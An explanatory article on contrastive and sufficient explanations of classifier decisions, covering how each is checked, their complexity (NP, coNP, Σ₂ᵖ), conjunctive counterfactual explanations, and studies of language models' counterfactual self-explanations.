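# Contrastive explanations and sufficient reasons: how each is checked, how they are linked, and which safety claims they support

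## Two kinds of explanation for a classifier's decision

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" or "decline" for a loan application. Researchers who want to explain a single decision with logical guarantees mostly use two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the input that guarantee the decision, whatever else is true of the input. A contrastive explanation is a set of facts about the input that, if changed, could have led to a different decision.

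*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both kinds of explanation with a journal that lets software accept or reject papers. An editor might tell a rejected author that the software rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, which is a sufficient reason. Or the editor might say that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas, which is a contrastive explanation. Both can be true of the same paper, but they need different evidence. The author can test the contrastive explanation by making the changes and resubmitting. Testing the sufficient reason requires showing that the software would reject every long paper in small print.

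### Definitions

Features are the separate quantities a classifier takes as input, such as an age, an income or a sensor reading. They are numbered 1 to n, and each has a set of allowed values. An input x = (x1, ..., xn) consists of one allowed value for each feature, and the classifier f maps it to a class f(x). The instance v is the input whose classification is being explained.

For any set S of features, a completion of S is a full input that keeps the features in S at the instance's values and gives the others any allowed values. The instance is one completion of S. If every feature has two allowed values and S leaves out m features, S has 2^m completions.

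A set S is **sufficient** if all its completions get the same class as the instance:

> for all x that agree with v on S, f(x) = f(v).

A set S is **contrastive** if some change to the features in S alone produces another class:

> there is an x that agrees with v outside S, with f(x) ≠ f(v).

Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives both formulas in nearly this form and points out that both properties still hold when features are added to a set. If S is sufficient, every completion of the larger set is also a completion of S, so it still gets the right class. If S is contrastive, the altered input that showed this still agrees with v outside the larger set. The set of all features is therefore always sufficient, but it is useless as an explanation. The interesting sets are those from which no feature can be removed without losing the property.

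A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any one feature, and a contrastive explanation is a contrastive set that stops being contrastive if it loses any one feature. Checking the loss of single features is enough to rule out smaller subsets. If a subset that lacks several features of a sufficient set S were still sufficient, every set between it and S would be sufficient too, including one that lacks only one feature of S.

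A sufficient reason is minimal if dropping any of its features would leave the rest insufficient, so a minimal reason need not be the smallest one. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, describe a toy classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time applicant, entrance exam passed, and good grades. It admits an applicant with all four in their favour, and this decision has three sufficient reasons: work experience and good grades; work experience, first-time status and the exam; and first-time status, the exam and good grades. The last two are minimal even though they are longer than the first.

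A sufficient reason can also differ from the rule that the classifier followed. Marques-Silva gives a small decision tree that tests five features to classify one input, although two of them are enough to determine the class.

*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out that sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations (AXp) or PI-explanations. "PI" stands for prime implicant, a term from the theory of Boolean functions for a minimal combination of variable settings that forces a function to be true. "Contrastive explanation" is usually abbreviated as CXp. Marques-Silva puts "weak" in front of AXp or CXp when a set need not be minimal. Barceló and colleagues call any sufficient set a "sufficient reason", minimal or not, so their theorems about sufficient reasons may concern different sets from those of Shih and colleagues.

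### A plant with four sensors

Suppose a plant has two pressure sensors, numbered 1 and 2, and two temperature sensors, numbered 3 and 4. Each feature is 1 if its sensor reads high and 0 if it reads low. The control system shuts the plant down when both pressure sensors are high or both temperature sensors are high:

> f(x) = (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4).

At the moment all four read high, so the instance is v = (1,1,1,1), and the plant shuts down.

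If sensors 1 and 2 are held at high, the plant shuts down in all four completions, (1,1,0,0), (1,1,0,1), (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1), so {1,2} is sufficient. It is also minimal, because the plant keeps running in (1,0,0,0), where only sensor 1 is held, and in (0,1,0,0), where only sensor 2 is held. By symmetry, {3,4} is also a sufficient reason. There are no others, because a set that contains neither pair leaves at least one pressure sensor and one temperature sensor free, and the plant keeps running when those two are low.

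The same observation yields four contrastive explanations. The plant keeps running only if at least one pressure sensor and at least one temperature sensor read low, and there are four ways to pick one of each.

| Features | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | Why did the plant shut down? | Both pressure sensors read high, and that is enough whatever the temperature sensors read. |
| {3,4} | Why did the plant shut down? | Both temperature sensors read high, and that is enough whatever the pressure sensors read. |
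| {1,3} | Why did it not keep running? | Sensors 1 and 3 read high. With those two low and the others unchanged, it would have kept running. |
| {1,4} | Why did it not keep running? | Sensors 1 and 4 read high. With those two low and the others unchanged, it would have kept running. |
| {2,3} | Why did it not keep running? | Sensors 2 and 3 read high. With those two low and the others unchanged, it would have kept running. |
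| {2,4} | Why did it not keep running? | Sensors 2 and 4 read high. With those two low and the others unchanged, it would have kept running. |

No single sensor is a contrastive explanation here, because the plant still shuts down if any one reading is changed to low. No single sensor is a sufficient reason either, because even with one reading held high, the other three can take values that keep the plant running.

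### The complement rule

Any set of features S is contrastive exactly when its complement R, the set of all features outside S, is not sufficient. S is contrastive if some x agrees with v on R and has f(x) ≠ f(v). R is sufficient if every x that agrees with v on R has f(x) = f(v), which is the negation of the condition for S to be contrastive.

The completion (0,1,0,1) of {2,4} keeps the plant running, so {2,4} is not sufficient and its complement {1,3} is contrastive. The set {3,4} is sufficient, so its complement {1,2} is not contrastive, which means that no change to the pressure sensors alone will stop the shutdown. Of the 16 sets of sensors, the seven that contain {1,2} or {3,4} are sufficient, and the complements of the other nine are the contrastive sets.

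The rule relates a set to its complement, so it doesn't determine whether a single set has both properties, one or neither. The set {1} is neither sufficient nor contrastive. In the admissions example, the set of work experience and good grades is both. An applicant with those two features is admitted regardless of the other features, and an applicant who lacks both is rejected even with the exam passed and first-time status. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) build the rule into their definition of a contrastive explanation, which is a minimal part of the instance whose removal leaves a remainder that no longer guarantees the class. They also prove a stronger link between the minimal sets of each kind, called the hitting-set duality.

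### Where the two notions come from

The contrastive notion came to computer science from research on how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people ask why an event P happened rather than some Q that they had expected. Miller takes the terms "fact" for P and "foil" for Q from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The right answer depends on the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor answer to why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot accounts for both.

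The formal definition keeps only part of this. Ignatiev and colleagues quote Miller as their source, but their basic definition addresses the question "why not any other class?", with no particular foil. This makes no difference for a classifier with two classes, since there is only one other class. With more classes, it can matter. A customer who asks why the bank offered a small loan rather than a large one might get a contrastive explanation that leads to no loan at all. Replacing f(x) ≠ f(v) with f(x) = d, where d is the class the customer had in mind, fixes this, but someone has to find out what d is.

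*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which identify minimal changes to the input that lead to a different outcome. The paper adds that people often conflate the two and that the distinction blurs when there are only two classes. By these definitions, what the logicians call a contrastive explanation is a counterfactual one.

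Not everyone agrees that every why-question has an implicit foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber allow for plain questions of fact, which people typically ask out of curiosity and which call for an unbroken causal chain. A sufficient reason fits a plain "why?" better than a contrastive explanation does, though it is a logical guarantee and is not meant to trace causes.

That second notion came from logic. Marques-Silva traces the recent work to two teams that arrived at it independently. Shih and colleagues started with Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features and compare it with a threshold. They converted such a classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives the same decisions, and used the diagram to compute the prime implicants that fit the instance. One of their classifiers predicted the party of a member of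 the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, its decision had 30 different sufficient reasons, and the shortest two used nine votes each, so a rigorous explanation isn't necessarily unique or especially short.

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), the other team, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, did not use the diagram, whose size can grow exponentially. Their method applies to any model that can be written as constraints for an automated reasoning program, and they tried it on neural networks.

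### Finding an explanation and checking one

A person can check all 16 inputs of a four-sensor classifier by hand. Shih and colleagues could enumerate all 65,536 inputs of the voting classifier by computer. A classifier with 300 yes-or-no features has about 2 × 10^90 inputs, which is too many for any computer to enumerate.

Complexity theory describes how the work needed to answer a question grows with the question's size. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows like a polynomial, such as n², rather than like 2^n, and a proof counts as short if its length grows like a polynomial. NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have short proofs that a fast algorithm can check, and coNP contains those whose no answers have such proofs. If f is fast to run, "Is S contrastive?" is in NP, because one altered input with a different class proves a yes. "Is S sufficient?" is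 then in coNP, because one completion with a different class proves a no. The complement rule links the two questions, since S is sufficient exactly when its complement is not contrastive.

Most theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, the hardest questions in coNP have no short proofs that the answer is yes.

A surprising recent result does not change this picture. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, describes an algorithm from OpenAI for 3-SAT, the standard NP problem of whether some setting of the variables makes a logical formula true. Its running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0, which many researchers had thought impossible. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the algorithm does not make 3-SAT a fast problem, and it does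 not provide short proofs for coNP problems.

The class Σ₂ᵖ (pronounced "sigma-two-p") lies a level above NP. It consists of questions that can be answered by guessing a set and then checking a claim about everything that fits it. One such question is whether an instance has a sufficient set of at most k features. The set itself is the natural proof of a yes, but whoever receives it must still check a claim about all its completions. Barceló and colleagues describe Σ₂ᵖ as NP with an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step, and note the strong belief that it is larger than NP. The corresponding question about contrastive sets stays in NP, because it is enough to guess a single input that differs from the instance in at most k features and is classified differently. The features that differ are the set, and the input proves that the set is contrastive.

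Checking a set that someone supplies is a different task from finding one when only the instance is given. For sufficient reasons, finding is not much harder than checking, provided that any minimal set will do. The procedure that Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva use starts from all n features and tries to drop each in turn, keeping only those whose removal would make the set insufficient. In the plant, dropping sensor 1 leaves {2,3,4}, which is sufficient, and dropping sensor 2 leaves {3,4}, which is also sufficient. Sensors 3 and 4 then have to stay. Trying the sensors in the opposite order gives {1,2}. The procedure takes n checks, each of a claim about all completions. Finding a sufficient set with the fewest features is harder, and in general is at the level of Σ₂ᵖ.

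The hard part of establishing that a set is contrastive is finding a suitable altered input. Anyone can then check that input by running the classifier twice, on the instance and on the altered input. But this shows only that the set is contrastive. To show that {1,3} needs both features, one must also show that no change to sensor 1 alone or sensor 3 alone keeps the plant running. By the complement rule, this is equivalent to showing that {2,3,4} and {1,2,4} are sufficient.

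## Why one input is enough to check a contrastive explanation

Suppose an engineer claims that the set {1,3} is contrastive for the plant's shutdown and offers the altered input (0,1,0,1) as proof. An input that proves a claim of this sort is a witness. The plant's operator, who has the classifier and the instance, can check it in four steps:

1. Confirm that every value in the witness is an allowed value for its feature.
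2. Compare the witness with the instance, feature by feature, and confirm that they agree everywhere outside the claimed set.
3. Run the classifier on the witness.
4. Compare the resulting class with the class of the instance.

All the values are 0 or 1, as required. The witness (0,1,0,1) and the instance (1,1,1,1) agree on sensors 2 and 4, the two outside the set {1,3}. At the witness, the classifier computes (0 and 1) or (0 and 1), which is false, so the plant keeps running. At the instance the plant shuts down, so {1,3} is contrastive.

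For a classifier with 300 yes-or-no features, the check takes at most 300 comparisons and one run of the classifier, plus a second run if the operator doubts the recorded class of the instance. The number of possible inputs doesn't affect this total.

A witness that passes the check proves that the set is contrastive, but a failed witness doesn't rule the set out. If the engineer had offered (0,1,1,1), the plant would still have shut down and the operator would have rejected the witness, even though {1,3} is contrastive. A pass also doesn't prove that the set is minimal, since (0,1,0,1) passes for {1,2,3} too.

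The operator doesn't need to know whether the witness came from a solver, a lucky guess or someone with an interest in the outcome. But the operator should run it on the deployed model, because search programs often work on a translation of the model into constraints, and rounding can make the translation and the model disagree when two classes have almost equal scores. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) used the optimisation program Gurobi to find witnesses for small neural networks, and required the new class to win by a minimum margin of about 0.0001. In 35.1% of cases, it won by only about that much. They reran the witnesses on the original networks.

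If a model's output varies from run to run, one run is not enough. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt to test claims that an edit would change a language model's behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Such evidence is statistical, though here the difference is large enough to leave little doubt.

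### Finding a witness

The check takes little computation because someone else has already done the search. Any input of another class can serve as a witness, because the features on which it differs from the instance form a contrastive set. A bank with one approved application on file can therefore find a contrastive set for every applicant it declines. But that set may contain nearly every feature, and the hard part is finding a small one.

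Barceló and colleagues studied this as a yes-or-no question: given a classifier, an instance and a number k, can changing at most k features change the class? A polynomial-time algorithm can answer this for decision trees and perceptrons. For multilayer ReLU networks, the question is NP-complete, which means it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

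The algorithm for a decision tree works from the leaves up and labels each node with the fewest changes needed to reach the other class from there. A leaf gets 0 if it gives the other class and infinity if it gives the instance's class. At every other node, the algorithm adds 1 to the label of the child on the branch that doesn't match the instance, then takes the smaller of the two children's values. Since no path tests the same feature twice, the root's label is the smallest number of changes needed to reach the other class. If the plant's tree tests the pressure sensors first, the node where the temperature tests begin gets a 1, because one low temperature reading is enough from there. Getting to that node takes one low pressure reading, so the root gets a 2.

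A perceptron adds up the weights of the features that are present and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 2, the threshold is 4, and an applicant has all three features, for a total of 10. Removing the feature with weight 5 leaves a total of 5, which is still above the threshold, so no single change can alter the class. Removing the features with weights 5 and 3 leaves 2, which is below the threshold, so the class changes. In general, it is enough to try the k changes that move the total furthest towards the threshold, because no other k changes can move it further.

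This shortcut fails for multilayer networks because their units can act as logic gates. A ReLU unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs that are 0 or 1, a unit that computes 1 − x acts as "not x", and one that computes x + y − 1 acts as "x and y". Networks can therefore compute any logical formula, which lets Barceló and colleagues translate vertex cover, an NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether one can pick at most k points in a diagram of points and lines so that every line has a picked point on at least one end.

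The translated network has one feature for each point and outputs 1 exactly when every line has at least one end whose feature is 1. The instance is all zeros, meaning no points are picked, so the network outputs 0. Changing at most k features to make the output 1 is the same task as picking at most k points that cover all the lines (a triangle needs two). A fast algorithm for finding the smallest change would therefore solve vertex cover fast.

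NP-completeness also requires the question to be in NP, which follows from the witness check. The question is NP-hard even for networks with only a few layers. However, Barceló and colleagues show that, under an unproved assumption about finer complexity classes, it is harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones if the weights have few digits.

The difficulty of finding an altered input that changes the class also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that give an input the majority class of its closest training examples in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*. If distance is measured in a straight line and the number of neighbours is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an altered input within a given distance whenever there is one. If distance is the sum of the differences, or the number of features that differ,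 the problem is NP-complete. Although this means the problem is hard in the worst case, modern solvers found explanations for single-neighbour classifiers in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. Changing 13 of the 784 pixels in one image of a handwritten 4 was enough for it to be classified as a 9.

### Asking a language model for its own witness

Researchers can take a shortcut with a language model by asking it what would have changed its answer. It replies with an altered input, which they can check like any other witness, by running the model on it.

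*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to seven models on three small prediction tasks. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. No task had more than four features or 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could have each model classify every input and see exactly where its answers changed. For each input, they asked the model for an altered version that would get the opposite answer, and ran the model on that version in a new conversation.

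When the researchers set no other condition, the altered inputs for the income task passed 97% of the time on average, but most were much further from the original than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the dataset, which had four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That house is a valid witness, but if the original differed from it in all four features, it proves only that the set of all four is contrastive.

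When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the pass rate on the income task fell to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found a closest possible input, measured by numerical distance rather than number of features, only 14.9% of the time. Most of the failures were edits too small to change the answer.

The failures don't seem to come mainly from the models' answers being unstable near the boundary. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed witnesses failed under every wording. They also read 30 of a DeepSeek model's reasoning traces and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. Telling it to make such predictions raised its pass rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

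Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran a similar test on ordinary text. Ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then made a minimal edit meant to reverse its own answer, and classified the edited text. The share of edits that reversed the answer ranged from 3% for the smallest Llama model to over 96% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

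These results look much better than those of Mayne and colleagues, but the tasks are easier in one respect. A model can reverse a film review's sentiment by replacing "dull" with "engaging", and nobody can work out the smallest edit that would have been enough, so Kalyvas and colleagues could measure only how much of the text stayed the same.

They also asked the models to name the decisive words before editing. This usually made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, but it didn't reliably make the edits work. For the largest Qwen model, the success rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%, so a reader who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the ones that failed more often.

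Running the check in a new conversation affects the result. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked models to rewrite school maths problems so that their own answer would become a given number. In one case the target was 25, the correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26. In new conversations, most models succeeded on less than 10% of these problems. The success rate rose considerably when the original answer and the request for a rewrite stayed in the conversation, which suggests that the models were then partly responding to the target.

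Newer models may have the same problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares three frontier models with six smaller ones on a related task, predicting their own behaviour, and finds no detectable improvement. The frontier models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they fitted the frontier models' own. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits to their prompts, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those effects equally well. So there is little reason to give a model's account of itself special weight, and anyone who can run the model can test the edit directly.

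### What one witness leaves open

A witness proves that some change to the chosen features changes the class, but not that every change to them will. Suppose a bank declines an applicant with an income of $30,000, and the witness is the same application with an income of $45,000. The applicant may still be declined if they raise their income to only $31,000.

The witness also keeps all the other features as they were. If the applicant reaches $45,000 but has taken on new debt, the new application is a different input, so the bank's explanation doesn't cover it.

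With yes-or-no features, only the second problem arises. A witness must flip every feature in the contrastive explanation, because if it left one unchanged, a smaller set would be contrastive. There is only one way to flip them all, so the explanation has exactly one witness.

Philosophers have a stricter standard for claims about what would have happened. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis count "if A had been true, B would have been true" as true when, of the worlds where A is true, B is true in all those closest to the actual one. Ignatiev and colleagues apply this to classifiers by treating inputs as worlds and measuring distance by the number of features on which they differ. A closest-world explanation lists all the inputs of another class that differ from the instance on the fewest features.

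Their example is a classifier with three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3 is true. The instance is (1,0,0), which gets 0. Two inputs that differ from it in one feature get 1, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), so the closest-world explanation is "if x2 or x3 had been 1". This explanation can fail for more distant inputs. In (0,1,0), x2 is 1, but the class is still 0.

Such a list can be very long, or infinite when features are continuous. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a more modest explanation that still covers more than one input.

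### Conjunctive counterfactual explanations

A conjunctive counterfactual explanation has three parts: a set of changed features, a witness, and a set of further features called the support. The changed features take the witness's values, the features in the support keep the instance's values, and all other features can take any value. The claim is that every input of this form gets a different class from the instance.

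In the example, one explanation has changed features {2}, witness (1,1,0) and support {1}. Setting x2 to 1 while x1 stays at 1 gives class 1, whatever x3 is. Another explanation has changed features {3}, witness (1,0,1) and empty support, because x3 = 1 is enough by itself to give class 1.

Every contrastive explanation C can be extended to an explanation of this kind, most simply by putting all the remaining features into the support. No feature is then free, so the claim covers only the witness, and the witness check has already established that claim.

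To cover more inputs, we can treat the witness as a new instance and look for a sufficient reason for its class. We drop features one at a time as before, but keep all those in C, and call the final set R. The support is the set of features in R that aren't in C. The witness and the original instance agree on these features because they differ only on C.

For the witness (1,1,0), feature 2 stays because it is the changed feature. Feature 1 also stays, because (0,1,0) gets class 0. We can drop feature 3, because (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) both get class 1. So R is {1,2} and the support is {1}.

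Ignatiev and colleagues prove that R needs every feature in C, although the procedure never tries to drop any of them. If part of R, lacking some feature in C, were enough to guarantee the witness's class, then an input with the witness's values on that part and the instance's values everywhere else would get that class. But this input would differ from the instance on only some of the features in C, so a smaller set than C would be contrastive, which contradicts the minimality of C. R is therefore a true sufficient reason for the witness, and it includes every suggested change.

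The full algorithm starts from any input of another class. It shrinks the set of changed features one feature at a time, updating the witness as it goes, and then shrinks the support. With n features, it makes fewer than 2n solver queries, though a single query can be hard.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 features, explaining 3,755 predictions each for ensembles of shallow decision trees and for ReLU networks. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and at most 1,121 trainable parameters. The algorithm ran on a laptop and finished every time. The median time was 0.5 seconds for the tree ensembles and 0.08 seconds for the networks, and the slowest network case took 28 seconds. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the times don't show how long the algorithm would take on large ones.

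Listing the closest worlds was much slower. The researchers tried it only on the tree ensembles, whose thresholds divide each feature's range into a finite number of intervals. The listing hit the five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases. In the cases that finished, the median number of closest worlds was 19 and the largest was 17,697.

They also compared their explanations with three popular methods that return a single altered input. In this experiment, DiCE samples random changes and then trims them. Growing Spheres samples further and further from the instance until the class changes. Wachter and colleagues' method minimises a penalty that combines the size of the change with the distance from the desired output.

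| Model | Method | Inputs that passed the check, of 3,755 | Mean features changed | Mean in the conjunctive explanation | Conjunctive explanation changes no more features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 87% of cases |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Trees | Wachter | 3,461 | 20.6 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 80% |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 97% |
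| Networks | Wachter | 3,357 | 20.1 | 2.0 | 99.7% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Wachter's method, which tries to minimize the total size of the changes rather than their number. DiCE does nearly as well as the new method on the networks and is faster on the trees, but DiCE doesn't guarantee anything beyond the input it returns.

Computing a sufficient reason for DiCE's altered input adds such a guarantee afterwards. When Ignatiev and colleagues did this for the tree ensembles, the sufficient reason left out at least one of DiCE's suggested changes in 22.6% of cases, so not all of the changes were needed for the guarantee.

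The more features a conjunctive explanation leaves free, the more inputs it covers. For the tree ensembles, 58% of features were free on average, or 49% when counting only the features the ensemble tests. For the networks, the average was only 17%, and in 22% of cases no feature was free, so the explanation covered only the witness. Choosing witnesses further from the decision boundary raised the average for networks to 22% and reduced the share of cases with no free features to 12%.

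The wider guarantee makes the explanation harder to check. For the plant, the changed features {1,3} with the witness (0,1,0,1) need no support, because the plant keeps running whenever sensors 1 and 3 are low. To confirm this by running the classifier, the operator has to try all four combinations of readings for sensors 2 and 4. With sensors 2 and 4 in the support, one run would be enough, but the claim would cover only one input. Each yes-or-no feature that moves out of the support doubles the number of inputs covered, and with continuous features there are too many inputs to try. Because the claim is now about all completions, the witness alone no longer proves it, though a single input can refute it.

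## Why a sufficiency claim has no known short witness

Suppose a program that reads handwritten digits takes images of 784 pixels, each black or white. Its developer claims that the values of 40 pixels in one particular image are enough to make the program read it as a 4. The other 744 pixels can each be black or white, so the claim covers 2^744 images, or about 10^224. A computer that had tested a billion of these images every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27 of them.

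A single completion that the model assigns to another class disproves the claim, and anyone can check it like any other witness. If the claim is true, the developer has no comparable object to hand over. The model will classify every tested completion as a 4, but this doesn't prove that it will classify the untested ones the same way.

If the program is a ReLU network and the claim is true of it, adding one unit can make the claim false. The unit counts how many of the 784 pixels match any one chosen completion, subtracts 783 and outputs the result if it is positive. It therefore outputs 1 on the chosen image and 0 on every other image. Connected to the output with a large enough weight, it changes the class of that image alone. The old and new networks agree on all the other completions, so a tester would almost certainly miss the difference. Random sampling can give evidence that such exceptions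 are rare, but it can't show that there are none.

Someone who read the weights could spot this unit easily. An algorithm might also work from the weights without listing the completions, so the number of completions doesn't determine how hard the check is. But complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that any algorithm can do the check quickly for every network.

### Checking sufficiency is coNP-complete

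Barceló and colleagues prove that "Is S sufficient?" is coNP-complete for multilayer ReLU networks. This means that the question is in coNP and that every other coNP problem can be translated into it quickly. To prove the second part, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be coNP-complete, and they use the tautology problem.

A tautology is a logical formula that is true for every setting of its variables, such as "x or not x". A sufficiency claim about the plant is a claim that holding certain sensors fixed turns the plant's formula into a tautology. Holding sensors 1 and 2 at high gives "(true and true) or (x3 and x4)", which is a tautology, so {1,2} is sufficient. Holding sensors 1 and 3 at high gives "x2 or x4", which is false when both are low, so {1,3} is not sufficient.

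The proof goes in the other direction and turns any formula F into a sufficiency claim:

1. Build a network that computes F, with one yes-or-no feature for each variable.
2. Take the input with all zeros as the instance and run the network on it. If the output is 0, F is false for that setting, so it is not a tautology and no further question is needed.
3. If the output is 1, ask whether the empty set is sufficient for this instance.

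The empty set fixes no features, so every input is a completion of it. The empty set is therefore sufficient exactly when the network outputs 1 on every input, that is, when F is a tautology. For example, "(x1 and x2) or not x1" is true at (0,0) but false at (1,0), so (1,0) shows that the formula is not a tautology and that the empty set is not sufficient.

The translation from formula to network must be fast. ReLU units can act as logic gates, so replacing each connective in the formula with a few units gives a network whose size grows only polynomially with the size of the formula.

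The argument also works for sets larger than the empty set, which is sufficient only if the classifier always gives the same answer. Add 40 new features, and let the network output 1 when F is true and all the new features are 1. In the instance, the new features are 1 and the old ones are 0. With the new features fixed at 1, the output depends only on F, so the set of new features is sufficient exactly when F is a tautology. In that case the set is also minimal, because the network outputs 0 whenever a new feature is 0. Checking a proposed sufficient reason with 40 features is therefore as hard as recognising tautologies.

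The result holds even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. With continuous features there are infinitely many completions, but a false claim still has a short refutation. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) point out in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that one can guess which ReLU units are active instead of guessing the input. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a fast algorithm can find an input that refutes the claim, if one exists.

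### What short proofs would imply

Suppose every true sufficiency claim about a network had a short proof that a fast algorithm could check. Every tautology would then have one too, because we could translate the tautology into a sufficiency claim and use that claim's proof. Every coNP problem translates into the tautology problem, so its yes answers would also have short proofs, which would put it in NP. Swapping yes and no answers would then put every NP problem in coNP, so the two classes would be equal.

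The converse also holds. If NP = coNP, every coNP question has short proofs of its yes answers, including "Is S sufficient?". A general format for short proofs of sufficiency would therefore settle one of the main open questions of complexity theory by showing that NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

The conjecture that NP ≠ coNP is stronger than the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. If P = NP, a checker could decide a sufficiency claim quickly without a proof. Even if P ≠ NP, NP and coNP might be equal, in which case sufficiency claims would have short proofs that are hard to find.

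The case for P ≠ NP is informal. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two main reasons to believe it: many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for all of NP. The post presents the second reason as more compelling, but still not a proof.

The theorem is about the worst case. If NP ≠ coNP, no format provides short proofs for all true claims about all networks, but any particular claim might still have one. For example, the sufficiency of {1,2} in the plant is obvious from the formula. A trained network may also have structure that makes a proof short. Verification programs try to exploit such structure, and in some cases they produce a certificate that others can check. We can't infer from the theorem how often they will succeed.

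### Finding a smallest sufficient set

An explanation with 40 pixels is more useful than one with 400, so people often want the sufficient set with the fewest features. The corresponding yes-or-no question is whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists. Even if we guess a set, we still have to check that it is sufficient, which is a claim about all its completions.

For multilayer networks, Barceló and colleagues prove that this question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP and coNP. They start from a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem about formulas made of terms joined by "or", such as "(x1 and x2 and x3) or (x4 and not x5)". Given such a formula and one of its terms, the problem is to decide whether at most k of that term's conditions are enough to make the whole formula true.

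This is almost the same as asking for a small sufficient set when the instance meets all of the term's conditions. But the instance also gives values to variables outside the term, and a small sufficient set might use those. To prevent this, the construction uses k + 1 copies of each outside variable and k + 1 versions of the formula, one for each set of copies. The network outputs 1 only if every version is true. A set of at most k features can't include an outside variable from every version, so at least one version has none of its outside variables in the set. If the set still guarantees that this version is true, the conditions it takes from the term must be enough by themselves.

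Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues show that finding a smallest sufficient set is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the free features can vary only within some distance of the instance, including for continuous inputs. Finding a set within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the smallest size is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard, for any ε > 0. For 784 features, the square root of n is 28, but results of this kind apply as n grows, not at any one size.

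They also analyse a much weaker kind of sufficiency, in which the class only has to stay the same when the other features take one fixed set of baseline values, such as an all-black image. One run of the classifier is enough to check this, but the guarantee covers only that one completion. Finding a smallest set of this kind is NP-complete, so the step up to Σ₂ᵖ comes from requiring the class to stay the same for all completions.

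### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The OpenAI algorithm described earlier refuted it in October 2026. The exponent of that algorithm's running time is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), as Computational Complexity explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which one of the company's internal models found independently. Both companies also published proofs that a computer can check.

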